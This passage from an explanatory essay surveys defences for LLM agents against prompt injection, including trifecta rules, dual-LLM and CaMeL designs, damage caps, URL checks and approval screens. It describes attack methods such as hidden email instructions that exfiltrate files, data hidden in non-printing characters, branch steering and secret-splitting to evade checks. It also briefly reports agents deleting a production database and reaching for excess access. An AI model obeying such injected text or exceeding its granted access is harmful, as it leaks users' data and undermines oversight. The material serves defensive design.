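Applied literally, this rule disables the email assistant once it reads a stranger's email. The stranger is not allowed to read the user's other mail, so the LLM is not allowed to open the next message. The rule is also too loose when hostile text comes from a trusted sender. If a finance director forwards a supplier's email, the rule gives the supplier's words the director's privileges, and a thief who logs in with a colleague's password gets the colleague's privileges. A builder therefore has to know who wrote each passage, and the "From" line of an email is not enough to establish that.

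Willison's best-known rule is based on an agent's abilities rather than on authors. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can fetch the data and send it to an attacker, while removing any one of them prevents the theft. The warning is mainly for people who connect tools themselves through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for plugging tools into LLM products, because no vendor can check the resulting combination. A single tool can provide all three. GitHub's official MCP server could read private code and public issues, which anyone can file, and it could publish what it read by proposing a code change.

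The outward channel is hard to remove because a link the user clicks can carry data out, just as an email can. The rule also covers only data theft, so an agent that cannot contact outsiders can still delete a year's records on a stranger's instructions.

Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session: it can process untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three in a single session must have supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

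Meta applies the rule to an imaginary Email-Bot. The bot can give up A by reading only mail from trusted senders, or B by working without any sensitive data, for instance in a test environment. It can give up C by sending mail only to trusted recipients or only after a person has approved the draft. An agent may also change its configuration partway through, for example by browsing the web without private data, then permanently switching off outside communication and opening internal systems.

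In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison called Meta's rule the best practical advice available. He soon added that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to anything private. Meta's wording partly covers this case because B includes sensitive systems, so an agent that can wipe a production database already has B. But someone has to decide which systems are sensitive, and an agent with access to none of them can still flood a public forum with spam. Meta leaves that harm to other measures.

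Giving up C also protects less than it seems to. An Email-Bot that writes only to colleagues cannot send files to a stranger, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues observe that such an assistant can still ask a colleague to approve something dangerous or ignore an alert. For unattended background work, however, the rule is too strict because nobody is there to approve anything, and Meta concedes that it fits such uses poorly.

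These rules apply to a whole session, so one newsletter in the inbox restricts everything the assistant does afterwards. Builders can set finer limits by dividing the work among several LLM calls.

### Six ways to divide the work

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that enforce such limits. They acknowledge that none of the resulting agents can carry out arbitrary tasks, and they doubt that any general-purpose agent built on the current kind of language model can offer reliable guarantees.

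In the action-selector pattern, the LLM translates a request into one or more actions from a fixed list and has no further role. A shop's chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or open the page for changing a password. The result goes straight to the customer and never returns to the model, so hostile text in the result cannot influence the model. A hostile customer can still trigger any action on the list, so every action has to be safe for any customer to trigger. The chatbot cannot summarise what an action returned or handle requests that its developers did not foresee.

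Context minimisation removes a user's words from the prompt once they are no longer needed. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds instructions to offer a huge discount. The LLM turns the message into a database query, the program deletes the message, and the LLM writes its answer from the query results alone. The customer still influences which records the query finds. In a chatbot that quotes medicine leaflets, a user could get the system to leave out the warnings, even though every sentence it displayed would be genuine. Anything the program keeps can also carry an attack. A medical chatbot might delete the patient's message but keep its own free-text summary of the symptoms, with the hostile instruction copied into it. Deleting the summary as well prevents this, but then the answer can't reflect what the patient said.

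Attacks through retrieved content need a different defense, such as plan-then-execute, in which the LLM fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If the user wants to send today's schedule to their boss, the LLM commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a step or change the recipient, although it can rewrite the body of the email. The protection depends on how much the plan specifies. If an assistant commits only to a search command and a move command, without fixing their arguments, a hidden instruction could still make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public drive. The pattern also doesn't suit investigations, where each step depends on what the previous one found.

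The map-reduce pattern stops one document from affecting how the system treats another. The program gives each document to a separate LLM that cannot take harmful actions, and each LLM returns a tightly limited answer, such as a number or a yes or no. A final step combines the answers. David C's recruitment tool could work this way, with one LLM per CV filling in years of experience and qualifications. A candidate could still use hidden text to raise their own score but could not lower other candidates' scores. The final step must not read the CVs, or hidden text in one could affect how the system treats the others. The tool therefore cannot write a free-form comparison of the best candidates, though it can insert facts into a template.

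How limited the answers need to be is open to dispute. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could receive untrusted documentation reduced to a formal list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison wonders whether that is safe, because a name such as `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()` fits the limit and might lead an agent to run a command that deletes files.

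Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged LLM receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined LLM reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, the controller, passes material between them. To summarise an email, the controller follows the privileged LLM's commands. It fetches the email and stores it as `$VAR1`, has the quarantined LLM summarise `$VAR1`, stores the result as `$VAR2`, and displays `$VAR2` to the user. The privileged LLM handles the variable names without receiving their contents.

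Instructions in the email therefore cannot reach the LLM that has the tools. The email can still determine what `$VAR2` contains, which could be a message that persuades the user to paste private data into a malicious website. The pattern also does not work for tasks where the privileged LLM must understand the content to choose its next step. Willison called his solution "pretty bad", partly because it is complicated and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged LLM would defeat it.

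Code-then-execute replaces the privileged LLM's step-by-step orders with a complete program that calls the tools and the quarantined LLMs. A program can contain loops and conditions, so it suits more tasks than a simple list of steps. But the program must cover everything the task might require, and hostile text can still alter the values that pass through it.

### Two patterns in the email assistant

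Suppose a user asks the email assistant to summarise the morning's messages and answer the routine ones. One message comes from a stranger who wants confidential information.

With plan-then-execute, the LLM fixes its steps before opening anything: fetch the messages, show a summary, and reply to the sender of each routine one. The plan contains no file search, so the stranger cannot start one. But the stranger may get a reply. If a single LLM reads all the messages and drafts all the replies, he can use his email to instruct it to include the contents of the other messages in the reply to him. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker can have stolen data encoded in non-printing characters, so a user who checks the draft may see nothing wrong.

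The dual LLM pattern removes this route if the controller starts a fresh quarantined LLM for each message. Each one reads a single email, labels it routine or not, and returns a summary and a draft, which the privileged LLM refers to only by name. The draft to the stranger is then based only on the stranger's own email. He can still get his message labelled as routine, make the assistant agree to something in the user's name, or put a lie in the summary.

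The problem returns when replies draw on company files. To tell a customer when an order will arrive, the quarantined LLM needs both the customer's email and the order record. If the file search returns a spreadsheet of all orders, a hostile customer can get the LLM to copy all of it into the reply. To prevent this, the system has to track what information went into a draft and who is allowed to see that information.

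### How CaMeL tracks data

Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, published a design in 2025 that keeps such a record. They called it CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Suppose the user asks the email assistant to send the third-quarter forecast to the accountant whom Priya mentioned in her last email. A privileged LLM reads the request, but not Priya's email, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python:

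```
message  = last_email(sender="Priya")
address  = ask_quarantined("Find the accountant's address", message, EmailAddress)
forecast = find_file("third-quarter forecast")
send_email(to=address, attachment=forecast)
```

CaMeL's interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. On the second line, it gives Priya's email to a quarantined LLM, which has no tools and must return an email address. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. These tags record where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). The interpreter computed `address` from `message`, so `address` counts as coming from Priya's email.

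Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a Python function that takes the requested call, its arguments and their tags, and returns a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason. A policy for `send_email` might allow the call only if the recipient is permitted to read everything in the message.

Now suppose Priya's email quotes a passage with a hidden instruction that makes the quarantined LLM return the attacker's address. The address is valid, and the program runs as before. A plain dual LLM system would send the forecast to the attacker. Willison, who proposed the dual LLM pattern, credits Debenedetti and colleagues with finding this flaw. CaMeL blocks the call because the attacker is not permitted to read the forecast.

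This technique is called information-flow control, and computer scientists developed it in the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain how to combine lists of readers. If the system computes a value $v$ from $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and $R$ denotes the people who may read a value, then

$$R(v) = R(v_1) \cap \dots \cap R(v_n).$$

A reply based on a customer's email and an internal spreadsheet may therefore go only to people allowed to read both. Integrity labels work similarly, marking a result as untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted. Because customers can't read the spreadsheet, the system blocks any reply to them based on it. This keeps the spreadsheet from a hostile customer, but it also prevents the assistant from giving an honest customer a delivery date. The builder could fix this by adding a narrower tool that looks up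 only that customer's orders and marks the result as readable by the customer.

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which tracks labels while its planning LLM chooses one action at a time instead of writing a complete program in advance. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES can hide the text in a variable. If the planner inspects the variable, its whole context becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as sending mail to an outside address. Alternatively, a quarantined LLM can extract a value from the text in a fixed format.

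With suitable policies, the FIDES planner stopped every injection in the AgentDojo benchmark. Every planner tested, including FIDES, allowed practical attacks when policy checks were switched off. Builders therefore need rules about where untrusted values may go, as well as separate LLMs to process those values.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

CaMeL guarantees that an outsider who controls the text of emails, files and web pages cannot make the system call a tool that the program does not call, or get a call past the policy by changing its arguments. Both limits hold even if the quarantined LLM follows every instruction from the attacker.

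CaMeL's security depends on several assumptions. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so if the user pastes in text from a malicious website, the privileged LLM may follow the attacker's instructions. It also trusts the system prompt and the output of certain tools. The privileged LLM has to write a correct program, since a mistake in the program can send the wrong file even without an attack. The initial tags have to be accurate, the policies have to forbid what the company wants to prevent, and the interpreter has to track every flow of data.

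The guarantee does not cover whether what the system reads is true, so a hostile email can still cause a false summary or determine which of two permitted accountants receives the forecast.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. In a simplified version of one example, a program sets a variable `rich` to true and changes it to false only if a customer's account balance is low. CaMeL marks `rich` as secret only when it runs the branch that changes it, so if the balance is high, `rich` stays unmarked. A later line can then send an email if `rich` is true, and the email's arrival reveals that the balance is high.

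Another leak comes from an ordinary loop outside the interpreter that reruns a program after a failure. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit of it, and enough attempts can reveal all of it. These leaks probably matter less in practice than in theory, because CaMeL's design stops an outsider from writing the program that would exploit them. However, Debenedetti and colleagues had not proved that their tracking was complete and described a formal treatment as important future work.

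Garby and colleagues supply such a proof for LLMbda, a small programming language they designed. They prove a form of noninterference, which means roughly that changing secret data cannot change the probabilities of what an outside observer sees, apart from whether the program finishes. Software checked the proof, which covers agents that write and run their own code. An agent built in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks. But even a perfectly enforced policy can permit something the user would have refused.

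Tracking also has to continue after the session ends. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) points out that untrusted text can spread through paraphrase, its influence on decisions and an agent's long-term memory. For example, the email assistant might save a note on Monday that a supplier has changed its bank account. If the memory stores no tags, the assistant may treat the note as its own knowledge when it answers an invoice on Friday. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) also stresses that unsafe behaviour can arise from influence as well as content. NeuroTaint, Cai and Wen's tracking tool, traced such flows much better than FIDES on their own benchmark of 400 scenarios, but it works offline, so it is more useful for investigating an attack than for blocking one.

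### Writing the policies

These limits depend on policies that somebody has to write and maintain. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of CaMeL, along with the burden on users of approving exceptions. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits that he has trouble with such policies himself and is nervous about asking ordinary users to think about them. Users complain when a policy is too strict, but one that is too loose may go unnoticed until an attacker exploits it.

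The work is more manageable if developers write one policy for each tool than if users write one for each task. The email assistant has one obviously dangerous tool. The interpreter could take its lists of readers from the company's file store, which already records who may open each document. Someone would still have to decide which outside partners may receive which files, and the existing permissions may be broader than the company realises.

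Nikolaou and colleagues have extended CaMeL to find some policy violations before a program runs. Their system, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a map of the possible orders in which its steps could run. A model checker, a standard tool for verifying software and hardware, then tests the policies on every path. One of the policies is

$$\mathbf{AG}\bigl(\text{call\_send\_money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient\_tainted} \lor \text{amount\_tainted})\bigr).$$

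$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path", so the formula permits a payment only if neither the recipient nor the amount derives from untrusted text.

CaMeL can check a payment when the program tries to make it, but it has no natural way to express a rule about the whole run, such as requiring an agent to resolve or escalate a security incident before it finishes. CaMeLoT can check such rules in advance. If a program breaks one, the model checker returns the offending path and the privileged LLM tries to repair the program, perhaps by adding a missing approval step, so a blocked request doesn't have to end the task.

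An LLM can also help translate written policies into logic. This saves work, but a mistranslation would make the system enforce the wrong rule. CaMeLoT also rejects some safe programs because of how it simplifies loops.

### Tasks that do not fit a plan

Costa and colleagues define which tasks a fixed plan can handle. Let $\mathrm{Sol}(t, d)$ be the set of action sequences that complete task $t$ when the available data are $d$, leaving out calls to the LLM. The task is data-independent if

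$$\bigcap_{d \in D} \mathrm{Sol}(t, d) \neq \varnothing.$$

A request passes this test if at least one sequence of tool calls, including the final response, works whatever the data contain. A request to complete today's tasks in a to-do app fails, because the list determines which tools the agent needs.

Some tasks look open-ended but only need a plan with more branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that look at a screen and click on it. The planning LLM cannot predict whether a cookie banner will cover a web page, but it can write a branch for each case. A quarantined model then reports what is on the screen, and the interpreter chooses the branch. An average plan contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo. About half the steps in a plan were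 fallbacks that did not run on a given attempt. The agents still completed far fewer tasks than the best unrestricted ones.

An attacker cannot add a branch to the plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner. The agent clicks on it as part of its planned routine for closing banners and lands on the attacker's website. Policies help little because a click at the same coordinates may log in, delete data or open a malicious page, depending on what the screen shows. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm each result. Both checks are probabilistic, and the researchers designed an attack on each.

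Branches do not help with the to-do list, or when the user tells the assistant to do what Anna asks in her email, because the instructions are in the text the assistant reads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that an email assistant's choice of actions should depend on untrusted text. As the first section explained, however, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats following newly discovered instructions as a normal part of an agent's work.

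In a compromise based on the privilege-drop rule, ordinary code could verify that Anna sent the message, and the system could then write a new program from it, limited to what Anna may ask of the user's assistant. That might include booking a meeting or requesting a file she can already open. This requires another policy, and it gives a stranger Anna's privileges if she forwards the stranger's text. It also does not work if the user tells the assistant to deal with whatever arrives in the inbox, since the next message could come from anyone. A builder who insists on a hard guarantee has to refuse the user's request or limit it to actions that would be safe for any stranger to trigger.

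## The case for assuming compromise and limiting the damage

Companies have always relied on employees whom a good liar can fool. A support clerk will sometimes believe a customer who lies about a missing refund, and an accounts clerk will sometimes pay a forged invoice. Their employers stay solvent anyway because software caps the refunds a clerk can give, a large payment needs a second person's approval, and someone notices the losses in time to reverse many of them. Supporters of this view would treat an agent the same way, letting it read messages from strangers and act on them as long as the company could withstand the worst that a stranger could make the agent do.

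The designs in the previous section also assume that an attack on the model will succeed, but they try to make certain outcomes impossible. Damage limitation lets an attack achieve something and controls how much. Suppose a hijacked agent can lose at most $c$ pounds per action, takes at most $r$ actions per hour, and runs for $t$ hours before someone stops it. If the company later recovers a share $q$ of the money, its loss $L$ satisfies

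$$L \le (1-q)\,c\,r\,t.$$

Refund caps reduce $c$, frequency limits reduce $r$, alerts reduce $t$, and reversible transactions increase $q$. A builder can work on all of these without knowing what the attack will look like.

### The agent as a support clerk

OpenAI argued for this approach in March 2026 on the grounds that prompt injection attacks had changed. Early attackers could simply add a line of instructions for AI agents to a Wikipedia page, and models that hadn't been trained on hostile text often obeyed it. Newer models resist such commands, so attackers now use social engineering, the kind of manipulation that fraudsters use on people.

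OpenAI's example, the restructuring email from the first section, never tells the assistant to ignore its instructions, and it places the theft among routine tasks such as finalising role descriptions by Wednesday. OpenAI reports that "AI firewalls", which classify incoming text as injections or ordinary content, do not usually catch attacks this well developed, because doing so would require detecting a lie. The email's 50% success rate in testing came from pairing it with one broad request to check every source that might bear on a new employee process, so it is weak evidence of how often injections work in general.

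A system that cannot reliably recognise lies can still limit the damage they do. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. The worker acts for the employer but deals with outsiders, some of whom invent stories or make threats. The employer sets rules but expects that someone will mislead the worker anyway, so it also uses ordinary software to cap refunds and flag likely phishing. OpenAI advises builders to ask what controls would be placed on a human in the agent's job, and then to build those.

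That is useful design advice, because most companies have already thought about what a junior employee may do alone. It is weak evidence of security, though. OpenAI states that such systems work against both social engineering and prompt injection, but gives no loss figures for either.

### Guarding the route from source to sink

Builders can use source-and-sink analysis to decide where to put controls. They list the sources and sinks, trace each route by which content from a source could influence a sink, and place a check on it. A hostile web page can do little if the agent that reads it can't act or send anything out. Like an action classifier, a check at the sink doesn't have to determine whether an email is truthful. OpenAI's rule for ChatGPT is that dangerous actions and transfers of sensitive information should not happen silently.

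Most attacks that OpenAI sees against ChatGPT are attempts to make it send a secret from a conversation to a third party. In most known cases, the model refuses because of its training. OpenAI built a safeguard called Safe Url for cases where an attack fools the model.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check on web addresses, which carried the stolen data in the invisible-image attack on ChatGPT's Mac app. Before the agent loads an address automatically, the system looks for that exact address in an index of public web pages. A crawler builds the index by exploring the web as a search engine does, without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. If the address is in the index, the agent loads it, because an address that the crawler found independently is unlikely to contain this user's secrets. If the address is missing, the system either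 tells the agent to try another way of doing the task or shows the user the address, warns that it may include information from the conversation, and lets the user decide whether to open it.

Safe Url therefore doesn't have to recognise the secret, and disguising the data won't help an attacker, because any newly composed address fails the comparison. Harmless addresses also fail if the crawler has never seen them, as with a link that a website generates for one customer. OpenAI rejected a simpler list of trusted sites because many trusted sites forward visitors elsewhere, and because a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

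According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, OpenAI acknowledges in its technical paper on the method that a hijacked agent can still leak small amounts of information through addresses that are already public. The blogger, who reported the original flaw to OpenAI in early 2023, considers the new check a significant improvement. He worries more about whether every OpenAI team will use it, since the company's macOS and iOS apps lacked an earlier version. Safe Url checks only the address, so a page that passes may still contain false information or further injections, and an email with the payroll file attached never goes through the check.

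Other developers have had similar trouble closing this route. Anthropic lets Claude's web-fetching tool open only exact addresses that the user has typed or that its search tool has returned, but a researcher found a gap in that rule (Willison, 2026). Chat software can open a second route. Many chat apps automatically fetch any posted link to show a preview, so a hijacked chatbot may only need to post a link to leak data (Willison, 2024). Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, found that an attacker could evade simple data-loss checks by splitting a secret over several requests. In their tests, limits at the network level worked better than limits written into the prompt.

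### Caps, sandboxes and actions that someone can undo

A cap is the easiest control to enforce because a program only has to count. Willison (2025) recommends strict spending limits on the credentials that an agent uses, which limit the loss if they are stolen. Credentials can also be restricted to a single task and set to expire after an hour. Even without an attacker, agents can try to use more access than they need. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account.

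A sandbox is an environment where a program can run without touching anything outside it. ChatGPT uses one for the small applications it creates for users, and asks for consent if an application tries to communicate unexpectedly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. These drawbacks lead people to give the sandbox more access. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a production database during development work, a well-known accident that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to production systems. The paper adds that permissions tend to grow with every click on "always allow", and that nothing in current products reduces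 them again.

Actions that can be undone may need less checking. Claude Code edits files inside the user's project without a classifier's approval, because version control lets the user inspect and undo the changes, but shell commands and web requests are checked. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a general scheme that grades each action by how much damage it could do and whether anyone could undo it. In this scheme, fixed rules block the most dangerous actions, other rules approve low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. A builder can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it, as email programs do when they hold a sent message for a few seconds.

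Logs and alerts reduce how long an attack can run. Claude Code, for example, counts the actions its classifier blocks. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops the agent and alerts the user, or ends the process if no user is present. A hijacked agent that keeps trying new ways to achieve the same goal will soon reach one of these limits.

### The controls in the email assistant

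For the email assistant, the company might allow thirty outgoing messages a day and hold any message to a new outside address for ten minutes. The assistant's credential would open only one user's mailbox and files and would expire at the end of the session. The assistant's window would not load remote images. A log would record which files the assistant opened before each message, and the security team would get an alert if the assistant searched for confidential files and then wrote to a new address.

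The stranger's email can now do less damage. Suppose the model follows its instructions, finds the payroll file and addresses it to him. The message is held because he is a new recipient, an alert goes out, and somebody has ten minutes to delete it. If he tries to get one of the user's colleagues to pay a false invoice, the message arrives, but the payment still needs a second person's approval. If he tries to send spam through the assistant, it sends at most thirty messages.

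Other attacks get through. A thief who controls a supplier's real account counts as an existing correspondent, so the system does not hold the reply. The message limit barely protects confidentiality, since the payroll file fits into one message. The delay also fails if nobody looks at the alert in time. The company could require the user to approve every attachment sent outside, but this helps only if the user reads the requests.

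### Do people read what they approve?

Fifteen of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues examined in April 2026 ask the user to approve actions as they come up. Claude Code users accepted 93% of these requests in an early count by Anthropic, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a rate of 97%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high acceptance rate does not by itself prove carelessness. Carelessness seems more likely, however, given Anthropic's finding that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

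Anthropic also commissioned the test, mentioned earlier, in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and its action classifier caught 89%. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The classifier blocked 800 commands that people had approved, while people stopped six that the classifier allowed.

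Approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading after too many requests, explains why refusals dropped late in a session, but not why testers who had seen few requests refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands. The testers had less reason to care because they were not working on their own code, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing human approval with its classifier. Even so, a real user would have to be several times more attentive than these testers to provide much protection.

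User review depends on people seeing requests, understanding what they authorise and being alert to risk. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. *Are You Sure?* (2026) argues that people are suspicious of an unexpected email, but that once they have delegated a task to an agent, they mainly want to know whether it has finished.

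Better approval requests do help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that look innocent on their own. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injected note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks the user for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request alone gives the user no reason to refuse.

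The researchers divided 80 unpaid volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each volunteer judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
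| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The consequence screen may have helped further by stating, for instance, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. After adjustment, it did 7.9 percentage points better than the full log, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also had an advantage over ordinary users, because judging requests was their whole task and half the requests were unsafe, whereas an office worker might see one attack in a year of approvals.

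Hossain and colleagues then let the monitoring software behind the consequence screen block actions itself. For one agent, the share of test runs with an unsafe outcome fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, while the agent completed slightly fewer ordinary tasks. When software can work out the consequence of an action, letting it enforce a rule may be safer than showing the consequence to a busy person. Someone still has to write the rule, as with CaMeL's policies.

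Supporters of confirmations reply that products should ask less often, and only about actions that matter. In a submission to the US government, summarised in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft argues that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. Anthropic's figure for rejected plans gives the reply some support, since people do seem to engage with a decision that covers a whole task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who admitted to clicking through familiar requests, proposes telling users whether they could undo an action and asking for extra confirmation when they could not. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the agent should pause if nobody answers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes that the system also monitor reviewers, because a reviewer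 who no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise has probably stopped checking the requests.

An attacker can adapt to these safeguards by targeting the person who approves the assistant's actions. The Singapore Consensus cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks that wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. The comparison with a company's payment rules is limited because the second person who approves a large payment has usually not been talking to the fraudster and can telephone the supplier. A user who approves the assistant's draft often knows only what the assistant has shown them. The email assistant's approval screen should therefore take the recipient, the attachment and the attachment's origin from the system's own records, and leave out the model's explanation.

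### Secrets cannot be recalled

A bank can sometimes return a payment, and an administrator can restore a deleted file from a backup, but nobody can undo the leak of a salary list once a stranger has read it. In the formula above, $q$ is zero for a leak like this, and $c$ may be very large because one message can hold a company's most valuable document.

Anthropic grades harm partly by how easily it can be undone. On its scale from 0 to 10, overwriting a scratch file scores 0 because the user can easily undo it, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10 because it irreversibly harms the whole company. Claude Code's classifier accordingly has a category of actions it should never approve, which includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally.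 This is stricter than asking the user to confirm, but the classifier can still make mistakes.

A company can replace a leaked password or access key within minutes, which makes the stolen copy useless. For information that can't be replaced, such as medical records or home addresses, the builder has to limit the damage in advance by restricting what the agent can read. The builder could let the email assistant open only files related to the current message, and only a limited number per session, so that a hijacked assistant would have less to leak. If losing even one file would be unacceptable, the builder needs a rule that prevents the transfer altogether, like the hard limits in the previous section.

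### One email, every user

A fraudster who deceives one support clerk has to start again with the next, because clerks differ in temperament and experience and warn each other. But thousands of companies may run agents on the same model, with the same weaknesses. An attacker who finds an email that works half the time can send it to all of them at almost no cost. A cap that keeps the loss from one hijacked agent tolerable does not make the combined loss from a hundred thousand tolerable. A later section gives the arithmetic.

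An agent that can send messages might also spread the attack. Mitchell (2026), in *'ZombieAgent' flaw exposes blind spots in ChatGPT AI*, reports a claim by the security company Radware that an injection hidden in ordinary content could make ChatGPT agents steal data and spread the attack between organisations, without any action by users. Radware benefits commercially from alarming findings, but the mechanism is plausible for any agent that reads mail from strangers and sends its own.

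Copying also has advantages for the defender. A provider can repair a shared model or safeguard once and protect every customer, whereas a company cannot retrain all its clerks overnight. The provider may also notice the same strange paragraph in thousands of inboxes, which no single company could see. Customers' products differ in their tools and permissions, so an email written for one will fail against some others. These advantages help only after somebody has found the attack and finished the repair. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, the flaw that Radware found was reported to OpenAI by a researcher in September 2025 and fixed in mid-December.

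Builders can adapt the controls to track activity across accounts. A retailer with ten thousand support agents can cap their total refunds and freeze all refunds when the total rises unusually fast. The provider of the email assistant can suspend outgoing attachments for every customer when several report the same attack. This would protect files that had not yet been sent, but it would also block every customer's legitimate attachments.

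## The case for keeping LLMs out of some products

Caps and delays do little to help when a single action can cause unacceptable harm. Suppose a police force wants an LLM to answer emails from other agencies about protected witnesses. One misdirected reply could tell a gang where a witness lives, and nobody could recall it. In the loss formula from the previous section, $q$ is zero and $c$ alone is intolerable.

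The argument against using an LLM applies when a product's worst outcome is unacceptable at any frequency and an outsider who finds the right wording may get the LLM to cause it. Ordinary code cannot always prevent this by forbidding the action. For example, it cannot simply block a product from sending addresses if the product's job is to send them to the right people. Hardening makes successful attacks rarer, but attackers can keep trying new wording. The function should then run on ordinary software or stay with people, rather than rely on an LLM that is "resilient enough."

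The argument for keeping an LLM out of a product works only if each of its steps is true. It fails for a shop's chatbot if the worst possible reply is merely embarrassing, and for a payments assistant if code can cap payments at sums the company can afford to lose. The argument therefore rules out some functions but not most LLM products.

### Who gives this advice

David C suggests, in one conditional sentence, that an LLM may be the wrong choice where the risk left after mitigation is still too high. Most of his advice is about building with LLMs more safely. He also tells builders to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, since a company that believed the claim would think it had no remaining risk to weigh.

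The security writer Bruce Schneier has moved towards a milder position. In a 2024 essay, *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, he warned that engineers use LLMs because they are easy to apply to almost anything, when a specialised kind of AI might suit the task better. In August 2025, in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, he wrote that no agentic system was secure against these attacks and that everybody should stop and think before deploying one. On 31 July 2026, commenting on test results for Claude Opus 5 in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, he repeated that preventing prompt injection is "impossible in the general case", but added that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases" and did not advise against deployment.

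In December 2025, the analyst firm Gartner advised companies against using AI browsers such as ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now* quotes the report, by Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts, as saying that heads of security "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future". Gartner's own article in Computer Weekly, *Why organisations must block AI browsers*, is less absolute and recommends blocking them until they mature, then running pilots. It advises companies that go ahead sooner to choose users who understand AI well, give them low-risk tasks without sensitive data, and tell them to stop the browser if it behaves erratically. A Japanese version published in February 2026, *企業がAIブラウザを当面禁止すべき理由* (Xu, 2026), kept the recommendation.

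Prompt injection is only one of Gartner's reasons. An AI browser may also send whatever is on the screen to the provider's servers, or book the wrong flight without any attacker involved. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* also lists the worry that employees will have the browser complete their security training. A model immune to injection would solve none of these problems. Xu's article also gives no measurable test for when a company may lift the block, so better results against attacks would not alone be enough to show that Gartner's conditions had been met.

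### What the impossibility proofs cover

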